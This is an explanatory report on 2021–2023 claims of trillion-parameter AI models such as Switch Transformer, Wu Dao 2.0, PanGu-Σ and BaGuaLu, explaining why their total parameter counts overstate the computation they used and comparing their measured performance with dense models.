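# Trillion-parameter record claims from sparse and recommendation models, 2021–2023

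## What a parameter count measures

Between 2021 and 2023, several research groups announced neural networks with between one trillion and 174 trillion parameters. A parameter is a number inside a model that training adjusts, and the parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. The standard of comparison was GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model that Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

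News outlets treated some of the new counts as records. Google's Switch Transformer "set a new record" in January 2021 with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to TechRadar's *China outstrips GPT-3 with even more ambitious AI language model*. A few months later, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's Wu Dao 2.0 reached 1.75 trillion, roughly ten times GPT-3's count according to Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony*. Ma, He and Qiu reported the largest figure in April 2022. Their paper, *BAGUALU*, described a system that could train models of 174 trillion parameters, a number they compared with the synapses of a human brain.

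These counts are not directly comparable. GPT-3 uses nearly all of its parameters on every piece of text it processes. The trillion-parameter models kept almost all of theirs in components that went mostly unused for any one input, so their counts give little idea of how much computation went into training them.

### Parameters in a transformer

GPT-3 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most modern language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3) and passes the list through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer transforms the list by multiplying it by large grids of numbers, called matrices, whose entries are the parameters. The parameters start out random. During training, the model predicts missing or upcoming tokens, and an algorithm calculates how a small change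 to each parameter would affect the prediction error, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

A layer has two parts. The attention part lets each token take in information from other tokens. If the list for a token has d numbers, this part normally has four d × d matrices, or 4d² parameters. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. One matrix expands the list to 4d numbers and another compresses it back to d, which takes 8d² parameters. The two parts add up to 12d², so *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the size of a standard transformer as 12 × layers × d². For GPT-3 this is 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion. The table that turns tokens into lists adds about 0.6 billion.

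Two-thirds of the parameters are therefore in the feed-forward part. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) found that this part works somewhat like a store of associations, in which particular patterns in the text trigger particular predictions about the next word. That is one reason to think extra parameters there might be useful, and the designers of most trillion-parameter language models put them there.

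### Dense models, experts and embedding tables

A dense model such as GPT-3 uses all or nearly all of its parameters on every input. Its active parameter count, the number of parameters used to process a single token, is therefore practically the same as its total.

A mixture-of-experts model is a sparse model that replaces the feed-forward network in some or all layers with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router that selects which of them process each token. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) describes how this works. The router multiplies the token's list of numbers by its own matrix to get one score per expert. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Only the experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the layer adds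 up their outputs, each weighted by its expert's probability. Earlier researchers had conjectured that a router had to compare at least two experts per token in order to learn, but Fedus and colleagues used one.

If a layer has 100 experts of one million parameters each and sends every token to a single expert, the experts hold 100 million parameters and each token uses one million of them. Every token also uses the layer's attention part, which by the proportions above would hold about half a million parameters. Leaving aside the tiny router, the full layer therefore has about 100.5 million parameters, of which about 1.5 million are active for each token. Doubling the number of experts to 200 roughly doubles the total but leaves the active count unchanged, so a designer can raise the total almost at will, as long as the machine has room to store it.

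Recommendation systems, which choose the videos or products that a website shows to a user, use an even smaller share of their parameters for each prediction because of their embedding tables. An embedding table stores a short row of numbers for each user, video or other ID. These numbers are parameters because training adjusts them. A table that covers one billion IDs with 100 numbers each has 100 billion parameters. To predict whether a user will watch a video, the system might look up 50 rows (the user, the video, some videos the user watched earlier) and feed them into an ordinary dense network. The prediction then uses only 5,000 of the table's 100 billion parameters.

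Recommendation models read their tables by lookup rather than matrix multiplication. Lian, Yuan and colleagues (2021) note in *Persia* that, with an efficient implementation, a larger table adds almost no computation. They write that the table can hold more than 99.99% of a model's parameters, which in a model of 100 trillion would leave fewer than 10 billion for the network that does nearly all of the arithmetic.

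A total parameter count is a good measure of memory. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PanGu-Σ*, estimate that a trillion-parameter model typically takes up 16 terabytes during training, including the values that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter. Storing and updating that many parameters is a real feat of engineering. But Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, warn that although the count helps to judge whether a model fits in memory, it is unlikely to be useful on its own as a measure of the resources a model needs. The count can also understate computation, because some models reuse the same parameters in several layers and so do a large amount of computation with few parameters.

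### The rule for training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. For transformers a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the sum of 2 FLOP for the forward pass and 4 FLOP for the backward pass. In the forward pass, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token. During training, the backward pass then calculates how the error depends on the parameters and on the intermediate results in each layer. Each of these two calculations takes about as much computation as the forward pass. The rule leaves out the direct comparisons between tokens in attention, which Brown and colleagues put at typically less than 10% of the total computation for the models they analysed.

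OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. This report compares the models that follow with this figure.

The formula counts only active parameters, those used on each token. Consider a hypothetical sparse model with one trillion parameters that uses 1% of them, or 10 billion, on each token. Training it on 300 billion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about one-seventeenth of GPT-3's training compute, although it has nearly six times as many parameters. Using the total in the formula would overstate the compute a hundredfold. Brown and colleagues made this kind of correction when they compared GPT-3 with T5, an earlier Google model. They counted 3 FLOP per parameter for T5 instead of 6 because only half of its parameters are active on any given token. For a recommendation model, the equivalent estimate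 includes the dense network but not the table.

Regulators now use the same arithmetic. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines include an example model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives its compute as 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 6 times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens.

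### M6-10T: ten trillion parameters in ten days

M6-10T, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 48 layers with 10,240 experts each (Lin, Yang and colleagues, *M6-10T*, 2021). Each expert consists of two matrices of 1,024 × 9,984 entries. The experts therefore hold 48 × 10,240 × 2 × 1,024 × 9,984 ≈ 10.05 trillion parameters, more than 57 times as many as GPT-3.

The training run took about ten days on 512 of Nvidia's V100 chips, or about 14 chip-years, compared with the roughly 300 that Lin and colleagues cite for GPT-3. A V100 can perform at most about 125 trillion operations per second, so 512 of them could perform at most about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP in ten days. The run must therefore have used less than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute.

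For much of the run, all 48 layers of the model shared a single set of about 209 billion parameters, instead of having ten trillion separate ones. Ten trillion parameters do not fit into the memory of 512 chips, and moving them in and out of the host computers' slower memory stretched each training step to around 180 seconds. Lin and colleagues therefore began with the shared set, which cut a step to 14 seconds on half as many chips. Later they copied it into every layer and let the 48 copies diverge as training continued. The whole run had 15,000 steps. At those speeds, only about 4,000 of the slower steps could fit into ten days, so for most of those 15,000 steps the model probably had about a fiftieth of its advertised parameters.

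After the same number of training samples, M6-10T predicted text better than Alibaba's previous model, which had one trillion parameters. Lin and colleagues left open whether this advantage would carry over to practical tasks, and their smaller trials are not encouraging. A dense model of 1.4 billion parameters, trained with the same two-stage method, scored 16.52 on a standard test of text prediction (lower is better), against 16.59 for a model a quarter of its size. It did slightly worse than the smaller model at summarising news. M6-10T did learn from its training, but it is best understood as a demonstration that a modest cluster can hold and update ten trillion parameters.

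### Why the count became the headline figure

Researchers had good reasons to watch parameter counts in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues had shown that each doubling of a language model's parameters multiplies its error by about 0.95, provided that data and computation do not limit the model. They also concluded that a developer with more computing power should use most of it to train a larger model. By their formula, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. GPT-3 followed four months later, with ten times the parameters of any earlier dense language model, and it could perform many tasks from a few examples in its input.

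The parameter count was also convenient. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* that anyone can usually work it out from a description of the architecture, whereas estimates of training compute are less certain. Having one number per model also made it easy to tell a story of growth. *Trillions of Parameters*, a 2021 retrospective, traces the sequence from 110 million in 2018 through GPT-2's 1.5 billion to GPT-3 and the first trillion-parameter model, and suggests that companies added parameters partly "to flex their muscles".

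For a while, parameter count was also a rough proxy for compute, because developers changed little else. Most large dense models of the period trained on about 300 billion tokens, so a model with more parameters had also used more computation. This relationship did not hold for sparse models. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments included no mixture-of-experts models, so their curve does not justify treating a trillion sparse parameters as equivalent to a trillion dense ones. Fedus and colleagues said explicitly that they were testing a separate hypothesis, that more parameters would help even with the computation per token held constant.

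In March 2022 the count lost much of its value for dense models too. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on varying amounts of text. They fitted the error L with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other two terms are the penalties for too small a model and too little data. The fitted exponents α and β were close, which means that as compute grows, each doubling of the parameters should come with about a doubling of the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues reached a different answer partly because they used the same training schedule for every model, however long it trained, which made short runs look worse than they needed to.

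Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction at full scale. Their company, DeepMind, had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. They used the same compute budget to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a collection of exam-like tests in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla also beat a dense model of 530 billion parameters on three of the four common-sense tests for which both had scores.

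This comparison covered only two large runs, but its central result has held up. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), other groups have also found that size and data should grow at roughly the same rate, although the best ratio depends on data quality. The usual rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 had fewer than two. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a dense one-trillion-parameter model would be the best use of a training budget only at about 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, some 400 times what GPT-3 took, and would need 21 trillion tokens.

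### The claims

The table lists the six systems in order of date. All are mixture-of-experts models except Persia, whose parameters lie in embedding tables.

| Name | Organisation | Date | Claimed parameters | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | Google | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | Mixture-of-experts, language |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | Mixture-of-experts, text and images |
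| M6-10T | Alibaba | October 2021 | 10 trillion | Mixture-of-experts, text and images |
| Persia | Kuaishou and ETH Zürich | November 2021 | 100 trillion | Embedding tables, recommendation |
| BaGuaLu | Tsinghua University and partners | April 2022 | 174 trillion | Mixture-of-experts, language and images |
| PanGu-Σ | Huawei | March 2023 | 1.085 trillion | Mixture-of-experts, language |

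## Switch Transformer and PanGu-Σ, two sparse models that were trained and tested

Google's Switch Transformer and Huawei's PanGu-Σ both have more than a trillion parameters, and their developers trained them long enough to compare them with dense models. Based on the published architectures, each token uses about 1.5 billion parameters in the largest Switch Transformer and 12.6 billion in PanGu-Σ.

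### Switch Transformer: one expert per token

Fedus and colleagues built on Google's dense model T5, in which an encoder reads the input text and a decoder writes the output. They replaced feed-forward networks with groups of experts and added a router that sends each token to only one expert in a group. The router can learn without comparing two experts because the model multiplies the chosen expert's output by the probability the router assigned to that expert. The router's parameters therefore affect the prediction error, so the training algorithm can adjust them.

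When each token goes to one expert instead of two, each expert needs room for half as many tokens, and the chips exchange less data. In a trial with 128 experts per layer, the fastest model using one expert per token took 62.8 hours to reach a set level of quality. The fastest model using two took 68.7 hours, and a dense T5 model with 739 million parameters took 131.1 hours on the same hardware.

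A router may send most tokens to a few favourite experts and leave the rest untrained. Each expert in Switch Transformer therefore has a fixed capacity, slightly above its even share of the tokens, and any surplus tokens skip the layer. To keep the surplus small (it was typically below 1%), Fedus and colleagues added a penalty to the training error:

penalty = 0.01 × n × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

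Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert. If the router spreads the tokens evenly, the penalty is 0.01. If it sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the penalty is n times as large.

### From 1.6 trillion parameters to 1.5 billion

The record model, Switch-C, has 15 encoder layers and 15 decoder layers, each with 2,048 experts. An expert consists of two matrices of 2,080 × 6,144 entries, or about 25.6 million parameters. The experts together hold

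30 × 2,048 × 2 × 2,080 × 6,144 ≈ 1.57 trillion

parameters, which is practically all of the published total of 1,571 billion.

A token uses one expert per layer, and 30 experts have about 0.77 billion parameters. The 45 attention blocks, with about 17 million parameters each, add about as much again. There are 45 because every decoder layer has a second block that takes in information from the encoder. That makes about 1.53 billion active parameters, or 0.1% of the total. This figure overstates what a single token uses, since each token passes through either the encoder (0.64 billion) or the decoder (0.89 billion).

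### How Switch-C performed

Fedus and colleagues compared Switch-C with T5-XXL, a dense model with 11 billion parameters, and Switch-XXL, a sparse model with 395 billion parameters that does as much computation per sequence of text as T5-XXL. They measured negative log perplexity, the average logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct missing token. Values closer to zero are better.

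| Model | Parameters | FLOP per sequence | Score at 250,000 steps | Score at 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL (dense) | 11 billion | 6.3 trillion | −1.147 | −1.095 |
| Switch-XXL | 395 billion | 6.3 trillion | −1.086 | −1.008 |
| Switch-C | 1,571 billion | 890 billion | −1.096 | −1.043 |

Switch-C beat T5-XXL with a seventh of the computation per sequence, and it reached the dense model's final score in half as many steps. Fedus and colleagues reported a fourfold speed-up for the same compute budget. Switch-C's true lead may be larger, because T5-XXL was trained on text with duplicated passages, which are easier to predict.

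Switch-XXL did better still, with a quarter of Switch-C's parameters and seven times its computation. It also did better on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a given passage. After further training for the task, it matched the reference answer exactly in 89.6% of cases, compared with 87.7% for Switch-C. Fedus and colleagues listed this gap among "striking anomalies" because the two models were similarly good at predicting text. They suggested that quality after such training depends on both FLOP per token and the number of parameters, in a way that nobody yet understood well.

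Most of the other large-scale tests used Switch-XXL, which had by then been trained on about half as much text as T5-XXL. It answered 47.5% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 42.9% for T5-XXL. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that depends more on reasoning, it scored 87.5 against 89.3. This fits the earlier finding that feed-forward networks work somewhat like a store of associations, since adding more of them seems to help with facts first.

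### Parameters as a fourth axis

Fedus and colleagues treated parameter count at constant computation as a fourth axis of scaling, alongside the model size, data and training compute that Kaplan and colleagues had studied. They agreed with the objection that Switch Transformer was better simply because it had more parameters, and said this was "by design".

The best evidence in the Switch Transformer paper comes from smaller models. The researchers added experts to a dense T5 model with 223 million parameters while keeping the computation per token the same. The score rose from −1.636 to −1.505 at 1.1 billion parameters, −1.444 at 3.8 billion and −1.427 at 14.7 billion. A version with 64 experts reached the same quality in 60,000 steps as the dense model did in 450,000.

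The extra parameters helped, but with sharply diminishing returns. The first fivefold increase brought nearly two-thirds of the total gain. The last doubling, from 7.4 to 14.7 billion parameters, improved the score by only 0.005.

### PanGu-Σ: forty models on a shared base

Ren and colleagues started from PanGu-α, a dense Huawei model with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. They kept the lower 32 layers dense and replaced the feed-forward network in each of the upper eight with 640 experts, divided into 40 groups of 16. Each group handles one domain: Chinese, English, a mixture of the two, program code, or one of 36 smaller domains such as law, poetry or another language. Every expert began as a copy of the feed-forward network it replaced.

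PanGu-Σ assigns tokens to experts by fixed rules instead of a trained router. The domain of a text determines the group of experts, and a fixed random table assigns each token in the vocabulary to one of the group's 16 experts. Within a Chinese text, a given token therefore always goes to the same expert in a layer, whatever its context. The model cannot learn a better assignment, but it needs no balancing penalty. With this design, chips exchange tokens only within a domain, and developers can add or remove a domain without affecting the others.

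Each expert has two matrices of 5,120 × 20,480 entries, or about 209.7 million parameters. With 640 experts in each of the 8 upper layers, the experts hold about 1.074 trillion parameters. The rest of the network adds about 11 billion, which gives the published total of 1.085 trillion. A token uses one expert in each upper layer, so it passes through as many parameters as it would in PanGu-α. The standard transformer formula gives 12 × 40 × 5,120² ≈ 12.6 billion parameters per token, or 1.2% of the total.

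Ren and colleagues estimated that training such a model would normally take more than 1,000 chips with 32 gigabytes of memory each, but they had 512 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. They therefore stored the experts in the host computers' memory and, at each step, copied to the chips only those needed for the current batch of text. The hosts then updated only these experts. This method made training 6.3 times faster, reaching about 69,900 tokens per second. At that speed, training on 329 billion tokens would have taken 54 days, but the run lasted about 100, so its average speed must have been much lower.

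The training was also very uneven. The four main domains received about 304 billion tokens and the 36 smaller ones about 25 billion, although the smaller domains' experts contain 0.97 trillion of the parameters. On average, an expert in a main domain processed about 4.8 billion tokens, while one in a smaller domain processed about 43 million. Nearly nine-tenths of PanGu-Σ's parameters, which started as copies of PanGu-α's, therefore received little further training.

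### How PanGu-Σ performed

For their main tests, Ren and colleagues extracted sub-models of about 38 billion parameters, each made up of the shared layers and one domain's experts. Extraction loses nothing, because Chinese text, for example, never reaches another domain's experts. They also intended these sub-models for deployment, since they considered running the full model unnecessary or impractical in most applications.

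Without any task-specific training, PanGu-Σ's Chinese sub-model averaged 64.62 across 16 datasets, compared with 60.66 for ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a Baidu model with 260 billion parameters. It scored higher on 11 of the 16. Almost all of its lead came from four fill-in-the-blank tests, including one where it scored 86.84 against 66.14. On the other 12 datasets, the two models' averages differ by about 0.3 points.

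PanGu-α averaged 48.57. PanGu-Σ scored 16 points higher with the same computation per token, but it had also trained on another 329 billion tokens. Ren and colleagues did not train a dense model on the same text, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the experts and how much from the data.

The English comparison is less favorable to PanGu-Σ. Its English sub-model averaged 64.62 on SuperGLUE (by coincidence the same figure as in Chinese), against 57.2 for a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. But GPT-3, a dense model, scored higher on six of the eight tasks, and its average was low mainly because it scored 0 on one task and 19.6 on another. PanGu-Σ was trained on only 112 billion English tokens, which may partly explain why it trailed on most tasks. Still, these results give little sign that the extra experts made it much stronger than a dense model with the same number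 of active parameters.

### The effective parameter count

Evidence that inactive parameters help predates both models. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) reported that a model with 4,096 experts, four of them active per input, had 24% lower perplexity than models using the same computation. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) described a Google model with 1.2 trillion parameters that outperformed GPT-3 on average across 29 tasks, while using a third of the energy to train and half the computation to run. However, different companies built the two models, so other differences between them may account for some of the advantage.

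Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, tried to put a number on the benefit. They trained 168 models with up to 512 experts per layer and fitted the error L with the formula

log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

N is the number of active parameters, and Ê is the number of experts, adjusted so that the benefit of adding experts levels off when there are very many. They used this to derive the effective parameter count, the size of the dense model that would perform as well as a given sparse one. For example, a model with 5 million active parameters and 128 experts matched a dense model of 55 million.

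The fitted value of c was positive, which means experts help less as the model grows. The benefit would disappear at 937 billion active parameters with the best of the three routing methods that Clark and colleagues tried, and at 83 billion with a fixed assignment of tokens to experts, similar to the one in PanGu-Σ.

For Switch-C, with 1.5 billion active parameters and 2,048 experts, the formula gives an effective count of about 7 billion. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates well beyond 512 experts and the coefficients hold only for models trained on 130 billion tokens. It may be too low, since Switch-C beat a dense model of 11 billion parameters. Both 7 billion and 11 billion are less than 1% of Switch-C's total of 1.57 trillion. For PanGu-Σ, with 16 experts available to each token, the coefficients for fixed assignment give around 16 billion. That is probably too high, because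 the coefficients are for models with experts in half of their layers, and PanGu-Σ has them in a fifth.

### A trillion sparse parameters against 13 billion dense ones

Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues at Meta (2021) made a more direct comparison in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*. They trained a 1.1-trillion-parameter sparse model and several dense models on the same data, for 300 billion tokens each. The table gives training compute relative to the smaller dense model, and average task accuracy without examples in the input (zero-shot) and with them (few-shot).

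| Model | Relative training compute | Zero-shot, six tasks | Few-shot, three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 6.7 billion | 1.0 | 72.2 | 69.3 |
| Sparse, 1.1 trillion | 1.3 | 75.0 | 70.1 |
| Dense, 13 billion | 1.9 | 74.2 | 71.8 |

The trillion-parameter model thus performed about as well as a dense model with 13 billion parameters, better on one measure and worse on the other. It needed about a third less compute to reach that performance.

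The compute saving depended on scale and task. On text unlike the training data, small sparse models matched dense ones that had used about four times as much compute, but for the largest models the factor was only about two. On mathematics problems, the trillion-parameter model barely beat the dense model with 6.7 billion parameters.

Further training on specific tasks lowered a 207-billion-parameter sparse model's score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, from 70.5% to 42.2%, while its dense counterpart's score rose from 58.4% to 74.1%. The training recipe may be the cause, since Artetxe and colleagues used the same one for sparse and dense models. Fedus and colleagues had seen improvements on most tasks with a recipe that randomly switched off a larger share of the values inside the experts during this stage.

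### Newer scaling laws for sparsity

Later work has overturned the conclusion that experts stop helping in large models. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) cite research that attributes the shrinking benefit partly to the design of the 2022 experiments, which trained every model on the same number of tokens and kept the size of the experts constant. In their own experiments at Apple, they fixed total training compute and varied the share of inactive experts up to 98%. Sparser models reached a lower error at every compute budget, with no sign that the advantage shrank as budgets grew.

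This is because a sparser model can store more and uses less compute per token, so the same compute budget covers more training tokens. But if memory caps the total number of parameters, a small model can become too sparse, because too few parameters remain active. Each degree of sparsity also has a best total size, beyond which the compute budget no longer covers enough training.

Abnar and colleagues also found that, among models that predicted text equally well, the denser ones did better at reading comprehension, including SQuAD, which resembles the anomaly in Switch-C. For most other kinds of task, the error in predicting text was a good guide to performance, however sparse the model was. They suggest that tasks like reading comprehension benefit from more computation per token when the model is in use, though they had not confirmed this.

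The most recent of these laws comes from Amazon. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, trained models with up to 79 billion parameters and fitted

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + j/((1−S)^δ N^γ G^η) + e

N is now the total number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and S the share of parameters that are inactive. G measures how finely the feed-forward network is split into experts. The first two terms and e have the same form as in Hoffmann and colleagues' law, and the other two terms are penalties for inactive parameters.

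Their coefficients give a rough estimate of how many extra parameters are needed to offset a reduction in computation. For example, a model might have 10 billion parameters, 0.5 billion of them active, and experts a quarter of the usual width. By the formula, it has the same error as a model with 3.8 billion parameters, half of them active, trained on the same number of tokens. The first model does about a quarter of the computation but needs 2.6 times as many parameters.

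Two other papers reach different conclusions about whether total or active parameters matter more. In the experiments of *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), total parameters alone explained 93% of the variation in performance and active parameters alone explained 64%. A formula with both and their interaction explained 99%. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives an upper bound on the error that depends on active parameters, not total parameters. Extra experts increase the bound only slightly, by an amount that grows with the logarithm of their number. But actual models can do better than this bound. The measurements are the stronger evidence, and they show a benefit from inactive parameters.

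How sparse a developer should make a model also depends on the hardware. In the fits by Sarkar and colleagues, the error kept falling as the inactive share rose from 50% to 98.1%, so a developer who counted only FLOP would always choose the sparsest model. Real machines run very sparse models less efficiently. Four servers with Nvidia B200 chips could not complete 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP of training within five days if more than 96% of the parameters were inactive. The best choice for that cluster was a less sparse model, with a predicted error 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest option. PanGu-Σ, at 98.8% inactive, and Switch-C, at 99.9%, are both sparser than the models these experiments covered.

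## The announcement of Wu Dao 2.0 and the capacity tests of BaGuaLu and Persia

The Switch Transformer and PanGu-Σ papers give the architecture, training data and test scores of their trillion-parameter models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence never published a comparable account of Wu Dao 2.0, the 1.75-trillion-parameter model it announced in June 2021. The BaGuaLu and Persia papers are detailed, but their largest models were used only in capacity tests, which show that a system can hold and update a model of a given size without training it to a useful result.

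### What the academy announced

The academy presented Wu Dao 2.0 at its annual conference in Beijing on 1 June 2021. Hua (2021) reported in *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布* that it had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 and had broken Switch Transformer's record of 1.6 trillion. The count of 1.75 trillion is exactly ten times GPT-3's 175 billion, which suggests that the developers chose it as a target. They could reach it by adding experts, since Wu Dao 2.0 is a mixture-of-experts model.

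The academy's leaders saw model size as a strategy. Its chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, compared large models to power plants that turn data into "smart capacities" for other applications, according to Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021). Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, pointed to the more practical motive of attracting attention with big numbers, which helps a laboratory hire people and find business partners.

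Some of the press treated the parameter count as a measure of ability. Feng, in *US-China tech war*, called Wu Dao 2.0 the world's most sophisticated language-processing model and wrote that models with more parameters are generally more sophisticated. Engadget described a single model that could seemingly do everything GPT-3 could and also predict protein structures. But Du had reported on launch day that a "sub-model" called Wensu made the protein predictions and that another, CogView, produced the best image-generation results.

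### FastMoE

Both Hua and Global Times credited software called FastMoE with making the trillion-parameter model possible. In early 2021, the only system that could train large mixture-of-experts models across many machines depended on Google's own chips and software. *FastMoE* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) presented an open alternative for ordinary graphics chips (GPUs) and PyTorch, a widely used programming framework. Its team, from Tsinghua University and the academy, included Tang Jie, who led the Wu Dao project.

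FastMoE spreads the experts over many chips. After the router picks an expert for each token, the chips exchange counts of the tokens each will receive, so that they can reserve enough memory, and then exchange the tokens. Each expert processes all its tokens in one batch, because GPUs are efficient only with large batches. The software then puts the results back in their original order. Each added chip can hold more experts, so the parameter count can grow in proportion to the number of chips.

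The published tests of FastMoE were small. Going from two GPUs to eight raised the speed from 10 to 25 trillion FLOP per second, but two GPUs were only half as fast as one because they spent time exchanging data. Jiaao He and colleagues also trained a language model with 96 experts per layer, which performed better than a model that did the same amount of computation without the extra experts. Tang later said that FastMoE was much faster than Google's system, but the paper compares its speed only with another PyTorch program on a single GPU. In January 2022, seven months after the launch of Wu Dao 2.0, *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022) noted that results from large-scale, complete training runs with FastMoE were not yet available.

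### The models shown under the Wu Dao name

After reviewing 26 Chinese models, Ding and Xiao (2023) concluded in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* that Wu Dao 2.0 had been "overhyped". They found that it was a series of models, not a single model that could do everything from writing text to predicting protein structures. At the launch, the academy's developers said the series had set new records on nine international benchmarks. The table lists four models in the series, with parameter counts and results from Ding and Xiao.

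| Model | Parameters | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogView | 4 billion | Generating images from text | Better than OpenAI's DALL-E on a standard image test |
| WenLan 2.0 | 5.3 billion | Relating images to text | Better than OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN |
| CPM-2 | 11 billion (dense), 198 billion (sparse) | Chinese and English text | Better than Google's mT5 on many tasks |
| M6 | 100 billion (sparse) | Images and Chinese text | Better than strong baselines at captioning and answering questions about images |

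CogView beat a 12-billion-parameter model three times its size. This was an achievement, but it is not evidence of the performance of Wu Dao 2.0, which has more than 400 times as many parameters as CogView.

Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* gives the best indication of where in Wu Dao the 1.75-trillion-parameter model belonged. It divides Wu Dao into four branches and links the model to Wen Hui, which covered poetry, captions and reasoning. However, it describes Wen Hui as "partly trained on" the model, which is ambiguous. The developers may have used the model to help train smaller ones, or the phrase may be a loose way of saying that it was one of Wen Hui's models.

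### What is known about the 1.75-trillion-parameter model

As of April 2023, Ding and Xiao knew of no paper that clearly described the largest model, which made its abilities difficult to assess. The launch reports and Tsinghua's article don't give its number of layers, experts or training tokens, or any test scores. Its active parameter count and training compute are therefore unknown.

Feng put the dataset at 4.9 terabytes of images and text, including 1.2 terabytes each of Chinese and English text. Tang gave a different breakdown with the same total on *Episode #091* of the podcast Eye on AI: about 1.5 terabytes of Chinese text, 1.4 of English text and 2 of images. Neither breakdown shows how much of this data the largest model processed.

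In the interview transcribed in *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022), Tang also said that his team had not compared Wu Dao with GPT-3 because it could not get access to GPT-3. As evidence of performance, he pointed to CogView's results against DALL-E. He added that the largest model was too expensive to offer online, although some Chinese companies had copied it onto hard disks for their own use. The team had published more than 20 smaller models, but some of its code ran only on the supercomputer.

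Tang did not say how far his team had trained the 1.75-trillion-parameter model. In his 2023 slides, *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*, he still presented it as a milestone, on a timeline between GPT-3 and GLM-130B. GLM-130B is a dense model that Tsinghua, the academy and the company Zhipu.AI released in 2022. It has less than a thirteenth as many parameters as the largest Wu Dao model, but its developers documented it far better. According to AMiner's *GLM-130B*, it had processed over 400 billion tokens by July 2022, and outsiders could reproduce more than 30 test results with the published code and parameters. Its MMLU score was 0.9 percentage points higher than GPT-3's.

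### BaGuaLu: 174 trillion parameters in three layers

Tang said in the interview that his team had "already trained" a still larger model, with 100 trillion parameters, the previous June, but had stopped long before it finished learning. "We just proved that we have the ability to do that," he said. He did not name the model, but it was probably a forerunner of BaGuaLu, since researchers from Tsinghua and the academy also built BaGuaLu for a Sunway supercomputer, and two of FastMoE's developers worked on it.

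The 174 trillion parameters of BaGuaLu's largest model are in only three layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3. Each layer has 96,000 experts, and each expert consists of two matrices of 4,096 × 73,728 entries. Together they hold

3 × 96,000 × 2 × 4,096 × 73,728 ≈ 173.9 trillion

parameters. A token passes through one expert in each layer, or about 1.8 billion parameters, and the attention parts add about 0.2 billion. That makes about 2 billion active parameters, or one in every 87,000. A conventional router that scores all 96,000 experts would add another 1.2 billion. Even with the router, the model uses fewer parameters per token than a smaller BaGuaLu model, which has 1.93 trillion parameters in total and about 5.6 billion active ones.

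Ma, He and Qiu report that the supercomputer sustained 230 petaFLOP per second (2.3 × 10^17) with the 174-trillion-parameter model, about a fifth of the 1.18 exaFLOP per second it sustained with a smaller model. One likely reason is that dividing the tokens among 96,000 experts gives each expert a very small batch, which tends to make matrix multiplication inefficient.

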